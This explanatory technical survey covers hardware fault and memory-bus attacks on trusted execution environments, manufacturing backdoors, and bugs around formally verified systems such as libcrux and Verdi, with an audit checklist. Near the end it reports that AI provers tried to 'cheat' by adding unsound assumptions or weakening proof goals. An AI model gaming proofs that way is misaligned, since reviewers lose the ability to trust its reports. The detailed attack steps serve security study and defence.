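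With p = 5, q = 11, e = 3 and m = 2, the correct signature is 18. A fault in the computation modulo 5 might give 7 instead. Then 7³ − 2 = 341 = 31 × 11, and the only prime factor 341 shares with N = 55 is 11.

Rowhammer lets an attacker's program flip bits in memory cells it never writes to, without any control over the voltage. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. As TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* explains, an attacker repeatedly activates one row of cells until charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and flips bits there.

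On the cloud server, those cells might belong to the translation table that confines the games company to its own memory. If an entry points to page 6 (0110 in binary), flipping the first bit makes it point to page 14 (1110), which may belong to the bank. The hypervisor would have made no mistake, and its integrity theorem would still hold for a machine whose memory changes only when something writes to it.

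### Radiation and deliberate glitches

Particles from cosmic rays and from radioactive traces in a chip's packaging also flip bits. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a candidate received 4,096 (2¹²) extra votes, and investigators suspected that a single bit had flipped. These faults occur at random, so they threaten reliability more than secrecy.

An attacker who has the device can cause a fault at a chosen time and place with a brief drop in supply voltage, a badly timed clock tick, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. For example, boot code may contain an instruction that stops the machine if a signature is wrong. If a glitch makes the processor skip that instruction, the machine runs the attacker's image even though the code is correct. *PoP DRAM* (2024), a conference talk on electromagnetic glitches, cites a 2017 experiment in which researchers used a laser to bypass a smartphone's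 secure boot. It also notes that manufacturers now often stack a memory chip on top of the processor, which makes such attacks less efficient.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Data that travels between a processor and its memory modules leaves the chip, where someone with physical access can attach equipment to the wires. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) encrypt memory partly for this reason. When Intel moved its TEE technology from PCs to servers, it raised the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, but gave up some protections to do so. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these losses. The server versions do not protect against replayed data, and their encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

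Attacks on this bus are older than the server versions. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues recovered a program's memory access patterns from the unencrypted address wires (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for such a set-up. Four later attacks cost far less and use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket.

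| Attack | Memory type | Equipment | TEEs affected | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Exposes SGX keys, bypasses SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Exposes SGX keys |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Exposes Intel keys, also undermines Nvidia's attestation |
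| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forges a virtual machine's measurement on TDX |

WireTap and TEE.fail only read the bus. Their target is the key that signs Intel's attestations, using an algorithm called ECDSA. To sign a message with hash h, the processor picks a secret random number k, derives a public number r from it, and computes the following, where d is the private key and n is a public constant:

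**s = (h + r × d) / k, modulo n**

Anyone who learns k can solve for the key: d = (s × k − h) / r, modulo n. The signing program uses k a few bits at a time to pick entries from a table. In TEE.fail, the attackers build a dictionary of the table entries' ciphertexts. When the program uses an entry, they look up its ciphertext and learn the bits that selected it, so they can recover the key from one signature.

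Constant-time programming keeps secrets out of branches and addresses, but it doesn't prevent this because the attackers can see when two encrypted values are equal. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code in an SEV-SNP virtual machine. A leakage contract that lets a load reveal only its address would not hold for an observer on the memory bus.

With an Intel key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date, the researchers could sign attestations for any computer, including one without a TEE. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran GPU workloads without any protection.

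Battering RAM changes what the processor reads by using an interposer to alter the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells. This gives attackers a second way into protected memory. The interposer does this only after the machine has started, so it avoids the checks that Intel and AMD added to their boot firmware against an earlier attack of this type. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the attack, put the cost of the interposer at less than 50 euros.

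DDR5 memory uses a different command format, which makes that trick impractical. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found another way to change what the processor reads, by making writes disappear. Their interposer introduces an error into a write command, so that the memory module discards it, and then blocks the module's error signal to the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. In an attack on Intel TDX, it works as follows:

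1. The attackers leave prepared data in a region of memory.
2. TDX's trusted firmware turns that region into a page table and fills it with empty entries.
3. The interposer drops those writes, so the attackers' data becomes the page table.
4. The attackers' own virtual machine can now reach any physical address.

They used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory. TDX has an optional stronger mode that prevents this, but even in that mode they could change the launch measurement of their own virtual machine to match a trusted one. The firmware issued every write correctly, but a proof of its code would have relied on the assumption that memory returns the last value written, so it would not have ruled out the attack.

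### How the vendors answered

Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not assign them a vulnerability number. It kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no mitigations. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies responded to DDRop the same way. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption in current processors through microcode.

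In one exception, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) provides firmware updates against a physical attack on the company's security processor, though it describes the attack as outside the threat model. Firmware can fix that kind of flaw, but it can't add freshness checks to a memory encryption engine that lacks them.

The vendors documented these limits, so the attacks don't show that the vendors broke a written promise. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address. Both positions make sense because customers buy enclaves for protection against the operator, while the vendors rely on the operator to guard the building.

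### When the owner is the adversary

A bank may reasonably trust a large cloud provider's guards and access controls. These protections don't help if the machine's owner is the party that needs constraining, such as a company that has promised a regulator to run only approved software. The owner doesn't have to get past guards, can take as long as necessary, and can replace a machine that breaks during an attack. The WireTap attack took under 45 minutes and the TEE.fail attack about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer whose employer builds on TEEs.

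An attestation would not alert the regulator, because it identifies the software and confirms that the processor is genuine, but does not show who has the machine. The essay points out that anyone can boot Google's published firmware on their own TDX machine and get an attestation that looks like one from Google's data centre. As a remedy, Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure locations. Both measures rely on trust in whoever guards the hardware instead of trust in its resistance to attack, so they can constrain an owner only if someone else guards it.

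### EUCLEAK and the meaning of a certificate

Buyers who worry about physical attacks often look for a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. An independent laboratory examines the design, tests the product and, at the higher levels, tries to break it with a specified amount of skill, time and equipment. The certificate records that this effort found no unacceptable weakness, whereas a proof covers every case that its model and assumptions allow.

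In 2024 the security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in the cryptographic library on Infineon security chips, including the one in the YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to accounts. The library had passed about 80 highest-level Common Criteria evaluations in 14 years. According to Roche's *EUCLEAK* slides, Infineon advertised the chip as suitable for certification up to EAL6+.

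The flaw is in how the library divided by k in the ECDSA formula. It computed the inverse of k modulo n with a form of Euclid's algorithm, whose number of steps depends on k. For example, when n = 11, the basic algorithm needs two divisions for k = 2 but four for k = 7. An attacker who has the device can measure its electromagnetic emissions during a signature, work out k and then d, and copy the key. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how NCC Group, another security company, later reproduced the attack. YubiKeys don't accept firmware updates, so devices with the old firmware kept the flaw.

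The product that failed in EUCLEAK had been certified but not formally verified. An attempt to prove that its code runs in constant time would have failed, because the algorithm's loop depends on a secret. Tools for such proofs existed for much of those 14 years, but the evaluators' methods did not expose the leak.

### Tampering during manufacture

A proof about a processor's register-transfer level (RTL) design applies to a chip only if the factory built the chip to that design. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed that a dishonest factory could add a backdoor with one tiny circuit containing a capacitor. The capacitor gains some charge each time a chosen wire switches and otherwise loses it. A program can fill the capacitor by switching the wire rapidly, and the circuit then turns on privileged mode. The trigger resembles the test shortcut that opened a protected register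 after 200 refused writes, but a model checker can't find this one by checking the RTL because the factory's circuit doesn't appear there.

Researchers showed in 2013 that a factory could sabotage a random number generator without adding any circuitry. They changed the impurities in a few transistors, which fixed those transistors' outputs but left the wiring as it was. The generator's numbers became predictable to the attacker but still passed the standard tests.

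Inspectors can grind a chip down layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip, so they can examine only samples and must assume the rest are the same. If a factory alters one chip in a thousand and the inspectors destroy 100 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Infrared light passes through silicon, so inspectors can look at a working chip from the back, but the resolution is too low to see individual transistors in modern designs.

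Tampering can also happen after manufacture. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that someone could plant an interposer while a server is in transit.

### Replies, and the assumptions behind them

Engineers have several defences against physical faults and attacks. Each replaces the digital abstraction, or the assumption that nobody touches the machine, with a weaker assumption that can still be false.

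Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word. In a common scheme, any two valid bit patterns differ in at least four positions. After one flip, the nearest valid pattern is the original, so the memory controller can restore it. After two flips, the controller can detect the error but not correct it. After three, the nearest valid pattern may be a different one, in which case the controller changes the word to a wrong value. The new assumption is that no more than two bits of a word flip before the controller next checks it.

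Nvidia recommended error correction as the defence against Rowhammer on its graphics processors. In August 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto disclosed GPUThor, an attack that defeated this defence on four workstation models. They varied how often they activated each row, which got around a separate mechanism that refreshes the neighbours of frequently activated rows. TechRadar reports that the error correction caught many of the resulting errors but twice corrected a triple error to the wrong value. An ordinary program on the graphics processor could use the attack to take full control of the host computer.

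Verifiers can also put faults into the model. They define a set F of possible faults and a limit f on their number, then prove:

**If at most f faults from F occur, every run satisfies the specification.**

Suppose boot code checks a signature twice before it runs an image, and the only fault in F is that the processor skips one instruction. With f = 1, the property holds because the attacker can skip only one of the checks. It fails with f = 2, or with f = 1 if F also includes changing the stored result that both checks read. The proof therefore needs a new assumption that the attacker can't cause faults outside F or more than f faults, which only experiments on the chip can support. An optimizing compiler may also remove the second check as redundant, so the proof should cover the compiled code.

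Masking protects secrets against measurements of power and electromagnetic emissions. The designer splits each secret bit x into two shares, a random bit x₀ and x₁ = x ⊕ x₀. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever x is. A masking proof shows that the values on any one wire in the circuit, or on any d wires in stronger versions, have a distribution that doesn't depend on the secrets.

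Multiplying two masked bits shows why masking needs a proof. One way to compute x × y from shares starts with x₀y₀ ⊕ x₀y₁, which equals x₀ × (y₀ ⊕ y₁), or x₀ × y. The wire carrying this value is always 0 when y = 0 but is 1 half the time when y = 1, so it leaks y even though the designer never meant to combine y's shares. Designers avoid this by mixing in a fresh random bit before they add the second product. The proof adds the assumptions that an attacker's measurement depends on at most d wires and that the random bits are good. In a real circuit, a gate whose inputs arrive at different moments can briefly combine shares, and neighbouring wires can influence each other, so some models let each measurement reveal more.

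For memory outside the processor, designers can restore freshness with a tree of version numbers and check values whose root stays on the chip. A dropped write then leaves an old version that no longer matches. The tree gets deeper as memory grows. With eight branches at each level and 64-byte blocks, it needs 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte, and a read may have to check several of them. This design adds the assumption that attackers can't get inside the chip.

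Tamper-responding enclosures are meant to keep attackers out. Some surround a device with a fine mesh of wires and erase its keys if anyone cuts or drills through the mesh. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a version inside the package. AMD attaches a second chip full of sensors to the back of the main one, where an attacker might otherwise watch the transistors with infrared light or aim a laser at them. The device won't start if someone removes the sensor chip. AMD says the hardware is not tamper-proof and expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027.

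Users who rely on an enclosure assume that its sensors will detect every intrusion before the attacker reaches the secret. They also have to trust whoever built and sealed the enclosure, because a shield that hides the chip from attackers can also hide it from inspectors.

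## Checking the tools and the joins to unverified code

Even if nobody tampers with the machine, a verified program can have faults that its proof does not cover. One tool usually derives the model used in the proof from the source code, a compiler separately turns the source into a binary, and the binary calls other code that has no proof. Either tool can introduce faults, and faults can also occur where verified code meets unverified code.

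### From the proof to the running program

| Component | What can go wrong | How to check or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts an invalid step | Keep it small, or recheck the proof with an independent checker |
| Solver | It calls a false formula true, or it crashes and the build continues | Make it output a proof for a separate checker |
| Translation from source code to logic | The model behaves differently from the source | Run the same tests on both, or write the program in the proof assistant's own language |
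| Compiler | The binary behaves differently from the source | Use a verified compiler, or check each binary, as seL4's developers do on 32-bit Arm |
| Wrapper code | It breaks a condition that the verified code relies on | Test that condition, or verify the wrapper too |
| Axioms about hardware instructions | They misdescribe what an instruction does | Compare them with real processors on many inputs |

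Even small checkers have had faults. The lecture notes in MIT CSAIL's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point to a list of critical bugs that Rocq's developers keep. The notes also warn that people can easily bypass a checker. Proof assistants let users "admit" a statement, or accept it without proof, so they can finish the rest of an argument first. In Lean, the placeholder for the missing proof is called "sorry". If a user forgets to replace a placeholder, the proof remains incomplete.

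Developers who write the program in the proof assistant's own language don't need a separate translation step. A reader's comment on the post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that for Lean this leaves only the compiler to worry about. Product teams rarely want to work that way, so most projects translate existing code.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes such a project at Microsoft. The team verified Rust code for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. A tool called Charon extracts the program from the Rust compiler, and another called Aeneas translates it into Lean definitions. Those definitions can run, so the team checks its models of Rust's standard library by running the same tests in Rust and Lean and comparing the results.

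Fast cryptographic code also uses special processor instructions, which Rust describes only by reference to the manufacturers' manuals. For 122 such operations, the team wrote a model in ordinary Rust, usually copying the manual's pseudocode line by line, and compared the models with the real instructions on suitable processors. For another 11, it wrote axioms, one of which is that a certain instruction performs one round of the AES cipher as the standard defines it.

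### Sixteen bugs in three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the most systematic search for faults around verified code. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly, and all three systems had machine-checked proofs.

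For more than eight months, the researchers read the code and specifications, wrote down what each system assumed, and tried to break those assumptions. They built a tool that reordered and duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. They did not look for faults in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers.

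They found 16 bugs:

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived. When saving its state, the shim deleted the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. It also separated commands with line breaks but did not check for line breaks inside a client's data, which let a client hide one command inside another. The proof of Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its shim used UDP, which may lose or repeat packets.

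One of the Verdi crashes happened inside code generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each missing log entry, so it ran out of stack memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof was sound, but its model had no stack limit. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug, so their result of zero protocol bugs does not mean the verified functions never crashed.

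A more alarming fault made IronFleet's build tool miss solver crashes. When the solver crashed, the verifier printed the number of errors found and then a notice of the crash, but the build tool read only the first message. It therefore reported success and produced a binary for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The solver shipped with IronFleet did crash, because its package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

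The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. If a client gets no answer, it sends its request again, and the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. Chapar's developers answered that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model says. Both replies are correct about the theorems, but a user who expected the usual behaviour would still get wrong results.

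For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. The location of the bugs is more informative, because a protocol bug can survive verification only if a matching fault in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a single mistake in a shim is enough to cause a bug. The faulty interface parts typically had only a few hundred lines, so testers can concentrate on them. The researchers' toolkit for testing these parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

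### A compiler, a file system and firmware

The verified C compiler CompCert shows a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. The testers compiled randomly generated C programs and looked for compiler crashes and for programs whose results differed between compilers. According to MIT CSAIL's notes, CompCert's bugs were in its unverified parts. These then included the front end, which translated C text into the form where the proof began.

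FSCQ is a file system proven not to lose data in a crash once a program has asked it to save that data. In 2018 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin simulated crashes and found that FSCQ could lose data even after a successful call to fdatasync, the request that forces a file's contents to disk. The fault was in unverified code that connected the file system to the rest of the machine. MIT CSAIL also lists a case in which FSCQ's connecting code called the wrong verified function. Separately, the specification of fdatasync did not match what some users expected.

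Firmware has the same joins to unverified code. Boot code reads from flash memory through a driver, as Verdi reads from a network through its shim, and a read may return less than the code expects. An updater that erases the old image before it has written the new one repeats Verdi's mistake with saved state, and could leave a server unable to start. A small controller often has only a few kilobytes of stack memory, so it is more likely than a large server to run out, and a proof that ignores the stack does not cover this failure. Firmware engineers also have fewer chances to find such faults, because each board needs its own device code and far fewer people test it.

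### Thirteen findings in libcrux

A 2026 dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux concerned both the joins to unverified code and whether the label "verified" was honest. The company Cryspen develops libcrux in Rust, and Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH use it. For newer algorithms, a tool called hax translates the Rust code into F\*, a language for writing proofs, and a solver helps check the translation against a specification.

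The cryptographer Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. (He calls the company CE Labs.) Nine of them were in unverified code:

- A substitute for a hardware instruction gave wrong results on some platforms.
- Code for different processors ordered bytes differently, which caused decryption failures in Signal.
- A 32-bit message counter returned to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages and reused nonces, the failure that also broke WPA2.
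- The library omitted a mandatory check on public keys, so an attacker could force a shared secret to be zero.
- One malformed message could crash a whole process.
- Anyone could turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid signature on the same message.
- Key generation for Ed25519 signatures applied one step twice.
- Two checks in the verifier for ML-DSA, a new signature standard, did not do what the standard requires.

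The other four were in specifications or proofs. Three concerned ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM works with numbers below q = 3329 and compresses some of them to d bits. To decompress a value y, it rounds q × y / 2ᵈ to the nearest whole number:

**⌊(q × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋**

The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. For d = 1 and y = 0, that gives ⌊1664/2⌋ = 832, when the answer should be 0. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, states that the formula was wrong on every input for five values of d. The error is real, but for d = 11, one of the five, the formula is wrong on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

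The specification of ML-KEM encryption also left out a conversion between two representations of a polynomial, so it added polynomials that were in different representations. One proof contained a false lemma that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit. For ML-DSA, an axiom described a multiplication instruction as multiplying one input by itself instead of by the other input.

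The Rust code was right where the two faulty ML-KEM specifications were wrong. An attempt to complete the proofs would probably have failed and exposed the errors, because correct code does not satisfy those specifications. Symbolic Software instead writes that complete proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. No proof failure appeared because the build settings admitted the module that linked the code to the specification. The settings also admitted slow modules by default, including the one with the false lemma, although a status file listed that module as fully verified.

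Kobeissi sorts such failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises:

- A processor-specific instruction behaves differently from its model.
- Code that calls a verified routine omits a required check or mishandles an error.
- A specification is consistent but leaves out something that users need, such as signatures with only one valid form.
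- Code that assembles verified parts puts them in the wrong order or uses the wrong variable.
- The specification or proof is itself wrong, often because nobody ran the check.

Kobeissi found the same types in Amazon's partly verified library AWS-LC, but thought Amazon managed them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon says its proofs cover only parts of the library, and it runs them on every code change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. These practices help users judge the proofs but do not make the whole library safe. In 2026 the security company AISLE reported several vulnerabilities in AWS-LC. In one, a function fully checked the certificates of only a message's last signer.

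### Cryspen's reply and what remains disputed

Cryspen answered on 12 February 2026, before Symbolic Software published the specification errors. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says the guarantees cover only verified modules, and users must also trust F\*, hax, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. He describes libcrux as young, pre-release software and says the documentation for each part states what has been verified.

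Bhargavan also reports on HACL\*, an older library he helped build. Its 245,000 lines of verified F\* code generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and it also has 1,800 lines of C stubs. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the stubs. This agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found.

His most contested claim is that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". If "verified code" means Rust code whose proofs a checker has accepted, Kobeissi's findings do not clearly refute the claim. The nine runtime faults were in code without proofs, and the false lemma was in a module that the default build did not check. But a reader of the status file would have thought this module was verified. If Cryspen uses the narrow meaning to defend its record, it must also use that meaning when it describes how much of its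 code is verified.

The two sides also disagree on a point of fact. Bhargavan writes that every proposed change "must reverify all the code before being merged", but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that turned on the check for slow modules. Anyone with a copy of the repository from that date can settle this.

Cryspen fixed many of the faults quickly. Its advisory of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of them. Symbolic Software (2026) records that Cryspen fixed the two ML-DSA verifier faults in March. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which takes Kobeissi's side, says that the build checked proofs for only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code and for none of its optimised Arm version. It also quotes Bhargavan telling The Register, a technology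 news site, that "we did not do great with these advisories".

In a second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi examined hax itself. He found three kinds of gap in its 35-phase translation and the libraries around it: some steps change what the program means, some operations have axioms that do not constrain their results, and some features let a developer insert facts without proof. He wrote five demonstration programs that each have a security flaw, yet compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning.

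He designed these programs to deceive, so they do not show that libcrux contains such flaws. They matter most when the person or AI system writing the code has a reason to make it look verified. Honest developers can reduce the risk by avoiding the features involved. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) cite Symbolic Software's analysis and say they used hax only for simple functions with bounded loops, where they consider it reliable.

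### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems can now write many of the proofs that used to take specialists years. The checker rejects an invalid proof whether an AI system or a person wrote it, so nobody has to trust the author, but people still have to review the specifications and axioms.

Klaus and colleagues applied two AI provers to cryptographic code used in Ethereum projects. One function in that code sets how far to shrink a problem in each round of a larger computation. In February 2026 the prover Aleph proved, by proving and combining smaller lemmas, that the function's result never exceeds a given maximum and never goes past the final target. People still had to write the specifications, find the loop invariants, and choose the axioms.

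Two details of this work show why audits are needed. Klaus and colleagues list six theorems for this function under the heading "What was proved", but explain elsewhere that in the public repository four of them still have "sorry" in place of a proof. When the tools could not translate a production function, the team wrote a simpler version by hand and verified that. The team describes the two versions as equivalent, but the proof covers only the simpler one.

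By September 2026, Ho and colleagues had delegated much more of the work to AI agents, which wrote about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof for 16,680 lines of Rust, including the loop invariants that Klaus and colleagues had needed people to find. On seven hard proofs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the only model tested that completed each one in a single session. The team estimates the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, which would come to tens of thousands of dollars for the whole library, not counting human review or work on the tools. The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years for about half as much code, although a kernel's functions depend on one another far more than cryptographic routines do.

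The proofs exposed an error in the Rust code for FrodoKEM, an algorithm whose Rust version SymCrypt does not yet distribute. A function that compares two arrays should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines all the differences into one 16-bit number D, subtracts 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the lowest 8 bits. If the arrays are equal, D = 0, and subtracting 1 sets all 32 bits to 1, so the function correctly returns 255. But if D = 65,535, the function wrongly returns 255 for two different arrays. Shifting by 16 bits instead fixes the error. A proof attempt also exposed a bug in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code, which the SymCrypt team found independently by testing.

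Ho and colleagues report that models still try to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal. Their agents therefore need a person's approval to change specifications, axioms or the program while working on proofs. People review the main theorems and about 2,800 lines of core specification and axioms, which agents may have helped to draft, but they don't need to read the proofs.

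The proofs still depend on more than Lean's small checker. The other trusted tools include Charon, Aeneas, the Rust compiler and two automatic proof procedures. These procedures run compiled code, and the checker accepts their results without repeating every computation. The theorems also don't cover timing leaks, which SymCrypt checks for with separate tests of the compiled binary.

### A checklist for auditing a verification boundary

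The verification boundary separates what has a machine-checked proof from what people trust without one. Kobeissi proposes auditing it in four steps that need only a text editor and command-line tools: mapping the boundary, comparing the specification with the standard, confirming that the proofs run, and comparing the public claims with the build. The list below adds tests based on work by Fonseca et al. and Ho et al.

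1. **Find every gap.** Search the proofs for "admit", "sorry" and axioms, the source for functions that the translator skips, and the build files for settings that accept whole modules unchecked.
2. **Run all the proofs** from a clean copy of the exact version in use, for the platform in use, with no module left out.
3. **Try to prove something false.** Insert a false statement, then stop the solver halfway through a run. The build should fail both times.
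4. **Read the specification beside the standard**, checking each constant, step and bound. If the specification can run, try it on the standard's published test cases.
5. **Disable a feature that users need** and verify the program again. If it still passes, the specification does not require that feature.
6. **Trace each axiom to its source.** Compare axioms about instructions with real hardware, and run any substitute code on the older or rarer processors that need it.
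7. **Write down what each side of a join expects**, then test incomplete reads, repeated messages, failed calls, full memory, counters at their limit and a crash in the middle of a write.
8. **Read the main theorems for added assumptions or weaker conclusions**, and compare them with the versions that people approved before the proof work began.
9. **Compare the advertised claim with the results**, including which property the proofs establish, on which platforms, and whether they cover the source code or the binary that users run.

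## Attacking a verified system to test its assumptions

An audit can show what a proof assumes about a machine, but checking whether the assumption is true requires running the machine. Researchers have thoroughly tested two small processors with security proofs in this way, and the processors failed many of the tests. The US military has also tested a helicopter, whose defences held.

### Turning assumptions into tests

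A tester can turn a written assumption directly into an experiment. seL4's developers, for example, assume that the boot code leaves the kernel in a consistent state, so a tester can stop the machine just after it boots and compare its memory with that state.

To find unwritten assumptions, testers can compare the model with the implementation and look for anything the hardware can do that the model rules out. Any such behaviour is a possible attack, because the proof does not cover it. Behaviour that the model allows but the hardware never produces is usually less serious, since the proof then covers cases that never happen.

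A system's builders tend to test for the dangers they already had in mind, so they can pay outsiders to attack it and let them choose their own targets. The outsiders need the source code and a foothold inside the system, or they may spend all their time breaking through unverified parts. Both sides have to agree in advance what counts as success. On the shared cloud server, the attackers could start with full control of the games company's virtual machine and win if they read or change one marked page of the bank's memory.

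### Two small processors with security proofs

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) attacked two research systems, Sancus and VRASED. Both extend the openMSP430, an open-source version of a 16-bit microcontroller. The openMSP430 has no cache, pipeline or address translation, so it should be much easier to model than a server processor.

Sancus runs trusted programs in enclaves, whose memory the hardware protects from all other code. An attacker can still interrupt an enclave with a timer, and the processor finishes its current instruction before it responds. In the Nemesis attack of 2018, researchers measured this delay to learn how long the instruction took. That time can reveal which way the enclave branched on a secret.

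In 2020 a team that included Van Bulck and Piessens added padding, so that the processor always takes equally long to respond. They also padded the return to the enclave. They then proved, by hand:

**If no attacker without interrupts can tell two enclaves apart, no attacker with interrupts can tell them apart either.**

Programmers can then ignore interrupts, though they still have to keep secrets from an attacker who simply times the whole program.

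VRASED, short for Verifiable Remote Attestation for Simple Embedded Devices, lets a remote party check what is in a device's memory. Only the attestation code may read the device's secret key, and small circuits reset the processor if other code tries to. The designers verified these circuits with a model checker and used verified cryptographic code. They combined the results into two claims about the whole device: its answer to the remote party matches the contents of its memory, and an attacker can't forge that answer.

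### What the attacks exposed

Bognar and colleagues sorted the faults into mismatches between model and implementation, missing attacker capabilities, and deductive errors. Van Bulck (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, counts more than 16 mismatches and omissions in the two systems, though this total may include two that other researchers found later. Seven of the faults were mismatches in Sancus. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list them, and each one suggests a simple test:

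| Assumption in the Sancus model | Possible test | Behaviour of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | Time every instruction | One takes 7 |
| Returning from an interrupt doesn't slow the next instruction | Time that instruction | It takes an extra cycle |
| An interrupted enclave resumes only once | Return from the same interrupt twice | The enclave resumes again |
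| The interrupt handler cannot restart the enclave | Jump to the enclave's entry point from the handler | The enclave restarts |
| There is only one enclave | Create a second | The processor allows it |
| Enclaves cannot access unprotected memory | Write to it from an enclave | The write succeeds |
| Enclaves cannot change how interrupts work | Turn interrupts off from an enclave | The enclave can interfere with them |

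The seven-cycle instruction defeats the padding. If an instruction has two cycles left when the interrupt arrives, the processor adds four cycles of padding to make six. It can't shorten seven cycles to six, so a seven-cycle delay reveals that the long instruction was running.

Writing to unprotected memory can reveal a secret even when the padding works. Suppose an enclave branches on a secret. One branch writes 42 to unprotected memory and then waits a cycle, while the other waits a cycle and then writes 42. Both branches take the same time and leave the same value in memory, so an attacker who can't interrupt the enclave learns nothing. An attacker who sets an interrupt for the first cycle finds 42 in memory only if the first branch ran.

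Direct memory access is the best example of a missing attacker capability. The proof covers an attacker who controls software and a timer, but not one who also controls a device with such access. The device can't read the enclave's memory, but it shares a bus with the enclave and has to wait when both need the bus at once. By measuring these waits, the attacker learns when the enclave accesses memory, and may be able to tell two branches apart even if they take the same time. The proof had no error on this point, but it covered a weaker attacker than a real system might face.

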